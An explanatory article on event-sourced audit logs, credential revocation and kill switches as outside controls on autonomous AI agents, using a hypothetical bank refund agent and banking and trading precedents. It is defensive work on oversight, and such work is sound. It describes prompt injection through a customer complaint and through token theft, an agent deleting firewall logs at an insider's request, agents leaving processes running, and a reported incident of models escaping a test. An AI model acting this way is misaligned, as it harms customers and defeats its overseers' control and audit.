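# Event-sourced audit logs and credential revocation for autonomous AI agents

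## Agents, event logs and credentials

An autonomous AI agent is a language model run in a loop to choose actions and carry them out on real systems. It may send payments, edit files or answer customers, often with nobody watching each step. The organisation that runs an agent can control it from outside by recording every action in an event log, an ordered record that programs can add to but the agent cannot delete from. It can also revoke the agent's credentials, the secrets and signed tokens that other systems require before they carry out the agent's requests. Both techniques come from ordinary business software and are much older than agents. Their main appeal is that neither relies on the model being honest or obedient.

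It is still unclear how well event logs and credential revocation carry over to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked industry how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how to make agents log their actions in a tamper-proof way. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advised using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

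### The agent and its harness

A language model takes in text and returns text. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the loop developers had to add to turn one into an agent. The loop prompts the model for an action, runs the tool it selects, feeds the result back and repeats. The program that runs this loop is called the harness. The model acts on outside systems, such as a payment system, only through the harness. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation with certain inputs, and the harness passes the call on and returns the result to the model as text.

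Ordinary software always sits between the model's choice and the outside world, and it can record or refuse a tool call. Many organisations put a gateway there, a service that checks each call before passing it on. The most important thing to check is whether a call has an effect, meaning a change outside the agent that the agent cannot undo by itself. Sending a payment has an effect in this sense, but reading a complaint does not.

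In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has one tool that reads customers' complaints, another that checks them against the bank's refund policy, and a third that pays the refunds. It may pay up to $200 per refund without a person's approval, and it pays about 60 refunds an hour. The six agencies would probably already consider this job too risky for an agent, but it is the kind of job that makes the two controls worth having.

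An agent can also delegate work, which means giving some of its permissions to another agent or process. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents create sub-agents on their own. To keep the example simple, the refund agent works alone.

### Debugging logs, audit logs and event sourcing

Programmers write debugging logs, with lines such as "policy check slow, retrying", to help themselves find faults. These logs are poor evidence of what an agent did because nobody guarantees that they are complete, any programmer can drop or reword lines, and the system usually discards them after some days or weeks.

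NIST's glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed the system and what operations they performed. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation from start to result. The second definition is the better target for an agent's records. A list of 60 payments an hour loosely counts as an audit log, but no one could use it to work out why the agent made the 37th.

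Most systems keep the audit log separate from the data they run on. The bank's database has a row for each complaint, and when the row's status changes from "open" to "paid", a separate piece of code records the change in the log. If a bug or an administrator changes the row without triggering that code, the bank's software still treats the refund as paid, but the audit log has no record of it.

Event sourcing removes the second copy. In the design that Microsoft's *Event Sourcing* describes, the system stores the full series of changes in an append-only store, treats that store as the authoritative record, and computes the current state from it. Each entry, called an event, is an unchangeable record of one thing that happened, with its time, actor and cause. The bank's program determines that a complaint is "paid" by processing the complaint's events in order. Processing them again later,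 from the start or from a saved point, is called replay, and it gives the state at any past moment as well as the present one. To reverse a change, the system adds a compensating event and leaves the old event as it was, so both the mistake and the correction stay visible.

An event-sourced log helps someone auditing an agent because a change missing from the log is also missing from the computed state, so somebody will probably notice the omission. This applies only to state that the bank computes from its own log. The payment service can send money out of the bank whether or not anyone wrote an event, so an auditor still needs to check the log against the payment service's own records.

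Microsoft advises that most systems don't justify the added complexity of event sourcing, and that moving to or from it takes a lot of work. dxw's *Event Sourcing* describes a team building a finance application for the British Business Bank. The team spent two days on the idea and liked the audit trail, but decided against it for the time being because the requirements were still unclear and the choice would be hard to undo. The team also looked at lighter options, such as adding an auditing library to an ordinary database, or a hybrid in which the program updates the database and stores an event in the same step.

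These objections matter less for an agent than for a whole banking application, because an agent's run is already a sequence of events. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps an append-only log of the run outside the harness. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. A bank could adopt event sourcing for its refund agent's runs without changing its other databases.

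The software for an append-only log only allows new entries to be added, but an administrator with access to the disk can still rewrite the file. A tamper-evident log is built to let people detect later changes, even ones they could not have prevented.

### Credentials, and who checks them

A credential is a secret or signed token that proves identity or permission to another system. The simplest is the API key, a long string that a service issues to a customer and checks for in each request. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* explains that a key identifies the calling project, meaning the application or site, while an authentication token identifies a user. A copy of Google's library documentation, gem.sh's *class Google::Auth::APIKeyCredentials*, adds that Google's keys do not expire. If five agents share one such key, the bank cannot use it to tell their requests apart or to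 cut off one agent without cutting off all five.

Access tokens came out of a similar problem. Before the OAuth standard, a person who wanted one application to fetch data from another often gave it their password, and could withdraw its access only by changing the password for every application that used it. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an authorization server instead issues an access token, a credential with a set scope and usually a short life. The program sends the token with each request to a resource server, the system that holds the data or does the work. The resource server must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. Hardt's example token lasts one hour (3,600 seconds), as does the refund agent's. OAuth matters for agents because, as Booth and colleagues note, it is the main way to authorize access in the Model Context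 Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

Some access tokens are only a reference number, which the resource server has to look up. Others contain their permissions and a signature, so the resource server can check them without contacting another system. The Government of Canada's *API Security Best Practices Primer* recommends a signed format, the JSON Web Token, wherever an interface exposes sensitive data. However, a server that relies only on the signed token will still accept it if it is revoked early.

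A refresh token is used to obtain new access tokens. The authorization server issues it, and it is sent back only to that server. Revoking an access token achieves little if the refresh token remains valid, because its holder can request another access token. Hardt advises against issuing refresh tokens to a program that acts on its own behalf. Such a program logs in to the authorization server with its own secret each time it needs a new access token. The refund agent works this way, so it has a client secret that lasts longer than its hourly token and is more valuable to steal.

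An agent can also identify itself with a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that a public key belongs to that agent. The receiving system checks the signature and validity dates, then makes the agent's software prove that it has the matching private key, which is never sent over the network. The Australian Signals Directorate wants developers to give every agent its own keys or certificates, and to have agents and services authenticate each other on every call.

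Revoking one of these credentials means making it invalid before it expires. Revocation rarely takes effect instantly. The revocation window is the time from the revocation order to the last moment any system accepts the credential.

### One refund, from complaint to payment

At 10:00 the authorization server issues the refund agent's access token, which is valid until 11:00. The bank keeps the token in a vault, and the gateway adds it to each outgoing call, much as a proxy does in Anthropic's design, where the harness never receives a credential. The gateway also writes the events. At 10:12 a customer complains that the bank charged an $80 fee twice.

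| Time | What happens | Event written | Credential check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:00 | The harness starts a run for complaint 4417 | Run started | None |
| 10:12:02 | The model calls the complaint tool | Complaint read | The complaint system checks the token |
| 10:12:05 | The model calls the policy tool | Policy checked: $80 allowed | The policy service checks the token |
| 10:12:09 | The model calls the payment tool | Payment requested: $80 | None yet |
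| 10:12:10 | The gateway adds the token and forwards the call | None | The payment service checks the token |
| 10:12:11 | The payment service pays and returns a payment number | Payment sent | None |

The payment is recorded as two events, a request and an outcome, because the gateway could crash between them. If a request has no outcome, somebody checks with the payment service whether the money was sent. Neither the model nor the harness can edit these events, because an agent that can change its logs can be told to delete them. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

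Revoking the token could have saved the $80 up until the check at 10:12:10, but only if the bank's payment service makes that check on every call. If the service had checked the token at 10:00 and cached the result, revoking it at 10:05 would have changed nothing. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that sorts support tickets keeps using authorization decisions that the system cached at start-up, and an attacker who has compromised one of its components moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

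Nor does a passed check show that the refund was right. It shows that the token was valid and covered the operation.

### Mistakes, manipulation and theft

An agent can do damage without being attacked. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) reported that an AI assistant achieved what its user asked for, but booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. The refund agent might similarly pay every complaint because payment closes complaints fastest. Revoking its token stops the payments, but they will start again when the agent gets a new token unless someone first changes its instructions, tools or limits.

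Outsiders can also steer an agent that is working correctly, usually through prompt injection, in which they put instructions into text that the model will read and the model follows them. Here, a complaint could include a line telling the agent to send $200 to a different account. Revoking the agent's credentials stops this too, but only temporarily, because the complaint is still in the queue and the agent will read it on its next run. The bank has to remove the text and look for other complaints like it before restarting the agent.

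If someone steals a credential, the agent may have done nothing wrong. Switching the agent off doesn't stop the thief, who sends requests from somewhere else. A thief who copied the token at 10:00 and kept to the agent's usual pace could take $12,000 by 11:00, in 60 refunds of $200, and has no particular reason to keep to that pace. A thief who had the client secret could fetch a new token every hour. Only revocation helps, and it has to cover whichever credential the thief has. Once the bank has closed the leak and issued new credentials, the agent can resume unchanged.

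Anthropic moved credentials out of the environment where the model's code runs. To steal tokens stored there, an attacker only needed an injected instruction that persuaded the model to read its own environment.

Staff often won't know at first which of these they are looking at. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. An event that names the refund agent's token is evidence that the token was used, but much weaker evidence of who used it. A thief who goes straight to the payment service bypasses the gateway, so the payment service will list payments that have no matching request in the event log, which gives the bank a clue.

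### What a log cannot stop and revocation cannot undo

The event log records what an agent did but doesn't stop it. If the refund agent pays 40 wrong refunds overnight, the log will record all 40 accurately without preventing any of them. Software that watches the log can raise an alarm, or stop the agent by triggering a revocation. In its July advice to organisations, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists logging of actions and outcomes as a separate measure from mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent.

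Revoking a credential prevents its future use but doesn't reverse payments already made, so the 40 customers still have the money. A compensating event will correct the bank's own records, but recovering the money takes new transactions and perhaps letters to the customers. Revoking the payment token doesn't halt the agent either. The harness keeps looping, and the model keeps generating payment requests that the payment service now rejects. Any other credential the agent uses remains valid until someone revokes it too.

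## How banks use event sourcing and control their own agents

Accountants corrected ledgers with compensating entries for centuries before programmers borrowed the idea, so banks are a good source of experience with append-only records. Securities firms have also had to learn how to stop an automated system that is spending money by mistake, and at least one learned by losing an enormous amount of money.

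### A wrong refund and its correction

Suppose a customer opens a bank account with $100. The bank owes her a refund of $48, but a clerk enters $480. (The refund agent could not have made this mistake alone, because it needs a person's approval for refunds above $200.) The next morning the clerk notices the error, reverses the entry and posts the correct refund.

| Entry | Event | Amount | Balance afterwards |
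|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account opened with a deposit | +$100 | $100 |
| 2 | Refund posted in error | +$480 | $580 |
| 3 | Entry 2 reversed | −$480 | $100 |
| 4 | Correct refund posted | +$48 | $148 |

The bank stores only the entries and computes the balance by adding them up: 100 + 480 − 480 + 48 = 148. The first two entries add up to $580, the balance the customer saw that evening. *Event sourcing after page 1* (Fangel, 2023), by an engineer at the Nordic bank Lunar, gives the same calculation as one line of code. The program starts with an empty account and applies each event in order to the result so far.

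If the clerk had overwritten 480 with 48, the balance would still be $148, but nobody could later explain why the customer's app had shown $580. For the same reason, entry 3 should name the entry it cancels, the person who posted it and the reason. A single correction of −$432 would have saved a line and also given $148, but no entry would match the $48 refund the bank owed, and anyone looking for it would have to calculate it from the other entries.

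Computing the balance from events also helps when two requests arrive at once. In Fangel's example, one program tries to withdraw 50 from an account that holds 100 while another tries to withdraw 60. Both compute a balance of 100, so both pass the funds check. Each then tries to write the next event in the account's stream (its sequence of events), and a uniqueness rule in the database accepts only one of them. If the withdrawal of 50 succeeds, the other program can try again, but it will then compute a balance of only 50. The same rule would stop two copies of the refund agent's harness from both paying complaint 4417, as long as each has to write its payment request before the money moves.

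### What Solaris and Lunar found

Two European banks have described building their core systems with event sourcing. Solaris, a German technology company with a banking licence, supplies banking services to other businesses. Lunar runs a banking app in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Lunar received its licence in August 2019 and went live on an event-sourced system in early 2020, according to *What we learned about event sourcing and DDD while building a bank* (Fangel, 2024).

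The engineers at solarisBank started with a conventional system that created, read, updated and deleted rows in a database. They wanted to be able to restore an earlier state after a bad change, and the bank's licence from the German financial regulator requires an audit log. They thought databases' built-in transaction logs were a poor fit for banking. With event sourcing, they correct corrupt data by adding an event. They say the audit log comes "completely for free", which is a slight overstatement given the costs they list later. They also say the design has no single point of failure because services no longer depend on each other, but every service now depends on the event store.

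Lunar had similar motives. In *Event driven architecture & hyper-growth @Lunar*, Fangel and Nielsen (2021) say the bank adopted event sourcing mainly for audit, and also because its engineers found it fun. In *Event Sourcing as the Foundation of Traceability*, Fangel (2020) said the aim was that the system should never be in a state the bank could not explain. Fangel thought complete correctness was impossible and wanted the bank to be able to tell a customer exactly where any missing money was. Three years later, Fangel reported that event sourcing had achieved this, "but not 100%". Fangel also said that it had made the system more complex and that nobody should use it for everything. About 100 of Lunar's roughly 300 services used it.

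These accounts come from engineers describing their own work, and neither bank gives an error rate or compares its system with a conventional one. They are therefore weak evidence that event sourcing makes a bank more reliable, but better evidence of what goes wrong, since the engineers had little reason to invent problems.

Lunar's first difficulty was long histories. By 2023 it had 800,000 account streams, some with more than 50,000 events, and a year later Fangel spoke of streams with half a million. Fangel and Nielsen found that computing an account's state from its whole history became a problem as customers made more payments. To address this, they used snapshots, which are saved copies of the computed state at known points in the stream. Fangel calls them an "absolute must-have" for long streams. In one of his examples, the snapshot holds a balance of 900. The program applies the two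 later events, a deposit of 100 and a withdrawal of 160, and gets 840 without reading the ten events before the snapshot.

An auditor should rely on the events as evidence, because a snapshot is only a convenience that anyone can delete and recompute from them. If the new snapshot differs from the old one, somebody has changed either the events or the program that reads them. For example, when Lunar's programmers change what an account's state contains, the old snapshots no longer fit the program, and the bank has to prepare new ones.

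It also helps to keep streams short. Fangel advises against recording every step of a transfer in the customer's account stream, which may go on for decades. Instead, each transfer gets its own short stream, and the account stream receives only the entries that affect the account. A bank can divide an agent's work the same way, by giving each run its own stream. The run that paid complaint 4417 produced five events, so a stream for one run will rarely need a snapshot. A single stream for all the refund agent's work would grow by about 300 events an hour.

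solarisBank's engineers point out that they can never drop support for an old event format, because they need the early events to compute the current state. Suppose the refund agent's first "payment sent" events hold only an amount, and the bank adds a currency field a year later. Every program that reads the log must still accept the old events, and the bank needs a record that those payments were all in dollars. This problem will probably arise sooner for agents than it did for accounts, because developers change an agent's tools much more often than banks change the definition of a deposit.

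Another drawback is delay. Computing everything from events is slow for a screen that lists a thousand accounts, so both banks keep separate read views, which are ordinary tables that a program updates as new events arrive. A read view is always slightly behind the log. Fangel and Nielsen had a worse problem because the updates did not happen consistently, and Lunar had to build a mechanism that guarantees every event is handled. If a customer sends the refund agent the same complaint twice and the policy tool looks for earlier refunds in a view that is a few seconds old, the tool will find none and allow another $80. It should check the events themselves, as Lunar does before a withdrawal.

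Events that nobody can change are also hard to reconcile with privacy law. Fangel lists the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, as a challenge for immutable data because it gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased. A bank that copies whole complaints into its event log will have trouble honouring an erasure request.

### Replaying events without paying twice

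At Lunar, programs called handlers receive each new event and act on it. One handler might update a read view, and another might send a transfer to the national clearing system, which moves money between banks. If the bank replays a year of events to rebuild a damaged view, it must rerun the first handler but not the second, or it will send that year's transfers again.

The simplest protection is to separate the code that computes state from the code that acts on the world, and to replay events only through the first. Lunar's design makes this separation, but it isn't enough by itself, because handlers can receive an event twice even without a replay. Lunar's system guarantees to deliver each event at least once, so it may deliver one again after a crash.

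Lunar therefore also relies on idempotency, which means that doing an operation several times has the same result as doing it once. A payment service can achieve this by requiring a unique key with every request. When it receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result and sends no money. If two customers' refunds shared a key, the service would treat the second as a repeat of the first, and the second customer would get nothing. Fangel and Nielsen report that identifiers they had expected to be unique, such as transaction IDs, were not.

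Timeouts show why this matters. In a transfer that Fangel works through, the program that talks to the clearing system records that the transfer timed out, and then records that it succeeded. The money had moved and only the reply was late. A program that took the timeout for a failure and sent the transfer again would have paid twice. Fangel describes idempotency as the only measure against timeouts and crashes. The refund agent is in the same position whenever the log holds a payment request with no outcome. Its harness should repeat the request with the same key, and must not let the model start afresh with a new one. (Replaying the model's own calls is harder, because the model may answer differently the second time.)

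### What the record-keeping rules require

Solaris needed an audit log for its licence, but a general duty to keep one provides little detail on how to do it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 is much more specific. It applies to brokers and dealers in securities, so it would not cover an agent that refunds fees on ordinary bank accounts. It still describes in detail what one regulator accepts as a record that nobody can change undetected.

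For years the rule required firms to keep electronic records in "write once, read many" storage, where nobody could rewrite or erase them. The SEC later added an audit trail as an alternative. The change took effect on 3 January 2023, and firms had to comply by 3 May 2023.

The rule still included this choice as of 16 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, part of the US government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. A firm that chooses the audit trail may modify and delete records, but its system must keep a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion. The trail must include enough information to re-create the original record and, where applicable, the identity of the individual who made the change. Under this option, the clerk could overwrite 480 with 48, provided the system kept the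 480, the time of the change and the clerk's name. With write-once storage, the clerk would have to post entries 3 and 4 instead, but an examiner could recover the 480 under either option.

An append-only log does not satisfy either option if an administrator can still rewrite the file on disk, even though event sourcing seems well suited to both. The firm needs storage that prevents such changes, or an audit trail that also covers administrators.

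The rule has other requirements that are easy to forget when logging an agent. Firms must keep some records for six years and others, including business communications, for three, and the records must be easily accessible for the first two years. The system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, and it must have a backup or equivalent. The firm must also be able to hand over records immediately, in both human-readable and usable electronic form. Many agent logs would fail the readability requirement, because only the engineers who built the harness can understand them.

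The rule was written with people in mind and refers to the "individual" who creates or changes a record. An agent is not an individual, so a firm that records only "refund agent" has arguably left out what an examiner most wants to know, which is who was responsible for the agent. The rule also does not cover whether a record was true when the firm made it.

European rules for algorithmic trading, in which a program decides the details of an order to buy or sell, deal with that last problem by requiring firms to check their logs against outside records. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to reconcile its own trading logs with information from trading venues, brokers and others, in real time where they supply it in real time. For the refund agent, this would mean comparing the event log with the payment service's list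 of payments throughout the day, not just at the end of the month. The regulation also requires a record of every material change to trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A bank could sensibly keep the same record of changes to an agent's model and instructions.

### Knight Capital and the kill switch

Knight Capital, a US broker whose orders made up about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its software. The incident did not involve AI, but it is probably the best-documented case of a firm that could not stop its own automated system.

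The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router malfunctioned. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and they did not retest it. In July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and, without its counter, kept sending orders.

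Customers had sent 212 small orders to that server. In about 45 minutes, those orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled but did not tell the router.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring tool did not display the limit, generate alerts, or stop orders, and it fell behind when volumes were high.

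Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, which kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg then started on those too. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

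A bank could easily repeat this with an agent. Its event log might show 40 wrong refunds to anyone who looked, just as Knight's e-mails and position monitor showed the fault. Staff who do not yet understand why an agent is misbehaving should cut off its access before looking for the cause, because trying to fix it while it runs can make things worse, as Knight's failed repair did.

The European Commission's regulation requires firms to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The firm must therefore be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm may combine switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders,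 or any subset of them, at once. An agent's owner can aim for the same standard, so that one decision stops the refund agent without a meeting between several teams.

Kill functionality cancels orders that the firm has sent but the market has not yet executed, whereas revoking a credential blocks new requests and may leave earlier ones in the queue. If the refund agent has requested 20 payments and the payment service has made 12, revoking the agent's token may not stop the other 8, so the bank has to cancel them separately.

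The regulation requires a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Staff who monitor trading must receive alerts within five seconds of the event. Knight's router would have tripped such a limit on repeated executions almost immediately. The equivalent for the refund agent is a limit somewhat above its usual 60 refunds an hour, enforced by the gateway or the payment service, not the agent.

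Trading venues must also operate their own kill functionality under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), for cases that include a member being technically unable to delete its orders. This arrangement suits agents well, because an agent may have compromised or overloaded the systems the bank would use to stop it. If the payment service can refuse the refund agent's requests by itself, the bank has a second way to stop the agent.

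These rules are starting to cover AI. In February, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that includes considerations on AI in trading. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, a firm that uses an outside provider's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the provider's consent. Many banks will get their agents from outside vendors and should want the same right to suspend them.

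How well firms comply is less clear. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority examined ten trading firms under its version of the rules. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate checks on orders before they went out. Many ran these checks inside the firm, so an order that failed them could not leave the firm's gateway. Some firms had no clear owner for the controls, and some had not listed who was allowed to operate each algorithm. The published findings do not cover whether the firms' kill switches worked.

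### How US banks restrict their own agents

In a November 2026 story carried by the Hindustan Times, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on agents they had built themselves. The banks were reacting to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems. According to the story, no bank had yet been affected by such an incident. Reuters does not link any particular measure to a named bank, and the number of sources for each claim varies considerably.

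| What banks are doing, according to Reuters | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created | Four |
| Keeping passwords and activity records away from agents | Three |
| Restricting agents' credentials and isolating test environments | Two |
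| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Testing backup processes for work that agents do | One |

The story's only named expert on these controls is Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US bank regulator. He said that banks are putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, but he did not describe any bank's controls. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to banks' concerns, but it doesn't reliably show which controls they have in place. For example, "reviewing" a kill switch could mean testing it live or only discussing it in a meeting.

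The refund agent's bank already uses the vault and the gateway to keep passwords and activity records away from its agent. One source told Reuters that banks also need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it.

A limit on running time stops an agent when its time is up, even if it goes wrong at 2 a.m. and no staff are awake to notice. This only works if something other than the agent enforces the limit and the harness does not immediately start a new run.

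The detail about processes matters because an agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. Reuters's four sources also said that banks are studying how to detect when an agent uses a human employee's credentials. If the refund agent had the clerk's password, it could still post refunds as the clerk after its own token was revoked, and the log would record them as the clerk's.

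The banks are testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. These backups probably determine whether anyone uses the kill switch. A manager who suspects that a fraud-detection agent has gone wrong will hesitate to stop it if that leaves the bank with no fraud detection. With a tested alternative, the manager can stop the agent on suspicion alone. The European trading rules similarly require a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market, to have other arrangements for its outstanding orders, and to test all this every year.

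There is less evidence about named banks, and it is older. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal report of June 2025, described two kinds of agent at BNY. One finds security weaknesses, writes code to fix them and requests a human manager's approval. The other validates payment instructions. BNY does not give them broad access to company information.

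Banks have said much more about outside agents. According to the National Law Review, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October 2026 that they do not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, while Wells Fargo put the risk on the customer. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has no audit trail of its own, like agents that share one API key, and the bank cannot cut it off without locking out the customer too. A bank has the same problem if its own agents share an employee's login.

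### What a reversing entry cannot fix

An agent's run is a series of events, so much of the banks' experience applies to it directly, including the warnings about old formats, views that update late, and repeated payments.

Adding a correction to the log fixes an account balance, but it usually does not undo what an agent has done. A balance is by definition the sum of its entries, so a reversing entry of −$480 removes the whole error. Most of what an agent affects is not calculated from the bank's log. Suppose an agent that answers customers' e-mails attaches a file of other customers' account numbers. The bank can add one event recording the mistake and another recording that it asked the recipient to delete the file. Both belong in the log, but the recipient still has the file and may have passed it on.

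Even financial transactions are harder to reverse than they look in a ledger. If the customer with the $480 refund had withdrawn $300 that evening, entries 3 and 4 would have left her account at −$152. The arithmetic would be right, but the bank would have to ask her for the money. Knight could in principle reverse every unwanted position by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold, but it lost the $460 million doing so.

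Before giving an agent a tool, a bank should ask who could undo the tool's effects. If the bank can undo them alone, in its own books, a good log and a prompt correction may be enough. If it would need a customer or another bank to cooperate, it should keep the amounts small. If nobody could undo them, as with a leaked file, the bank has to prevent them by requiring a person's approval or denying the agent access to the file.

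A delay can help with some of these. Kill functionality is useful to traders because an order often waits in the market before it executes, and a bank can create a similar wait. If it held each of the refund agent's payments for ten minutes, about ten refunds would be waiting at any time, and staff who stopped the agent could cancel up to $2,000 of payments. It could hold outgoing e-mails with attachments in the same way. Customers would get their refunds ten minutes later, which few would notice.

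## Deciding what to record and where to record it

The bank can make the event log the source of truth for its refund agent, or it can keep its data in ordinary tables and write a separate audit log. The separate log is much less work. dxw's team decided against event sourcing for the British Business Bank. dxw published the same small account program written both ways, and the version built on an event-sourcing library is about twice as long. New programmers also have to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking before they can safely change event-sourced code.

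However, a separate log can stop matching the data when something changes a row without writing to the log. The hybrid that dxw considered makes this less likely because it writes the row and the event in one transaction, so the database keeps either both or neither. The hybrid doesn't protect against manual edits, and the transaction can't include the payment, which happens in another company's or department's system.

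If the log is the source of truth, a program can find drift by recomputing the state from the events and comparing it with the tables that staff use. An ordinary audit log rarely holds enough detail to recompute the state. For the refund agent, event sourcing is probably worthwhile for the runs, since they are short and few people need to search them. The hybrid should be enough for the complaints table.

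### What each event should hold

A log can list every action and still omit the details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned, so the action is "covered" but not "recoverable". An entry that reads "Payment tool called, success" would have the same fault, because it omits how much the agent paid and to whom.

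Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields that follow an action from the model's proposal to its result.

| Field | What it holds | For the $80 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and inputs the model proposed | Pay $80 to the customer's account for complaint 4417 |
| Policy check | Which rules ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Refund policy, version 12: allowed |
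| Human approval | Who approved, what they were shown and when | None needed under $200 |
| Execution | The request that software actually sent | The same payment, with key 4417-A |
| Effects | The response, error or change that followed | Payment number 88213 |
| Context provenance | What the model had read, and whether the system was live or a test | Complaint 4417 and the policy result; live |
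| Code provenance | Versions of the agent's program and tools | Harness 3.1, payment tool 2.0 |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None; the agent works alone |

The log needs separate fields for intent and execution because other software sits between them. If a bug makes the payment tool convert dollars to cents twice, the tool will send $8,000 when the model asked for $80. Without both fields, the bank might spend a week examining the model instead of the tool. The code field should also include the model version, which the eight fields do not name explicitly.

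Structured fields make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated log and searched for the policy check on the harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The gap would probably be smaller against a mature logging product, because a plain text log is a weak baseline and the researchers wrote both the failure and the queries.

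Human approval is the easiest field to get wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the firm's policy requires a permission from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment, and the server never issued one. The confirmation shows only that the chat interface logged an event under that user's account. The bank should have its approval system write the approval, outside the agent's control, and tie it to an exact amount and account. One approval can cover a listed batch of refunds so that staff don't have to approve each one separately.

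*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft expired in September 2026. It requires 11 fields in every record: the record's identifier, the time, the agent, the agent's version, the session, the type of action, details, the outcome, a trust level, a pointer to the previous record, and that record's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the record does). Fields for human involvement and the model's version are optional. The seven action types are tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a person, errors, and lifecycle events such as starting and stopping. These types cover events, such as a crash, that a schema built around single actions can miss.

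For privacy, Sharif's format stores a hash of each tool call's inputs and keeps the inputs out of the log. In the draft's example, an agent transfers £500. The recipient appears nowhere in readable form, and the amount appears only as the "cost estimate" of an earlier decision. An auditor would need a second store holding the originals, which the draft permits but does not require. Someone can also sometimes recover hashed inputs by guessing. A refund of up to $200 can be only one of 20,000 amounts, so anyone who knows the other inputs can hash every possibility and look for the match. It would be better to record the amount and an internal account number openly and keep the complaint's text elsewhere, with its hash in the log. The bank can then erase the text if the customer has a right to that.

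Another IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has better prospects because an IETF working group has adopted its proposal. A related IETF draft lists its minimum audit fields, which include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the authorization decision and any revocation. Zhao points out that the fields include the action requested but not the inputs that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A bank that logged only these fields would therefore have a record of its refunds but not enough information to recover them.

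Sharif designed the format for Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Sharif gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed it. According to Zhao, the requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given question about an agent, so a bank has to work that out for itself.

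### One refund as five events

The gateway's five events for complaint 4417 also need identifiers and pointers to their causes. The first event holds the version numbers so that the others do not have to repeat them.

| Event | Time | Content | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4417-1 | 10:12:00 | Run started; versions of model, harness and tools | Complaint 4417 |
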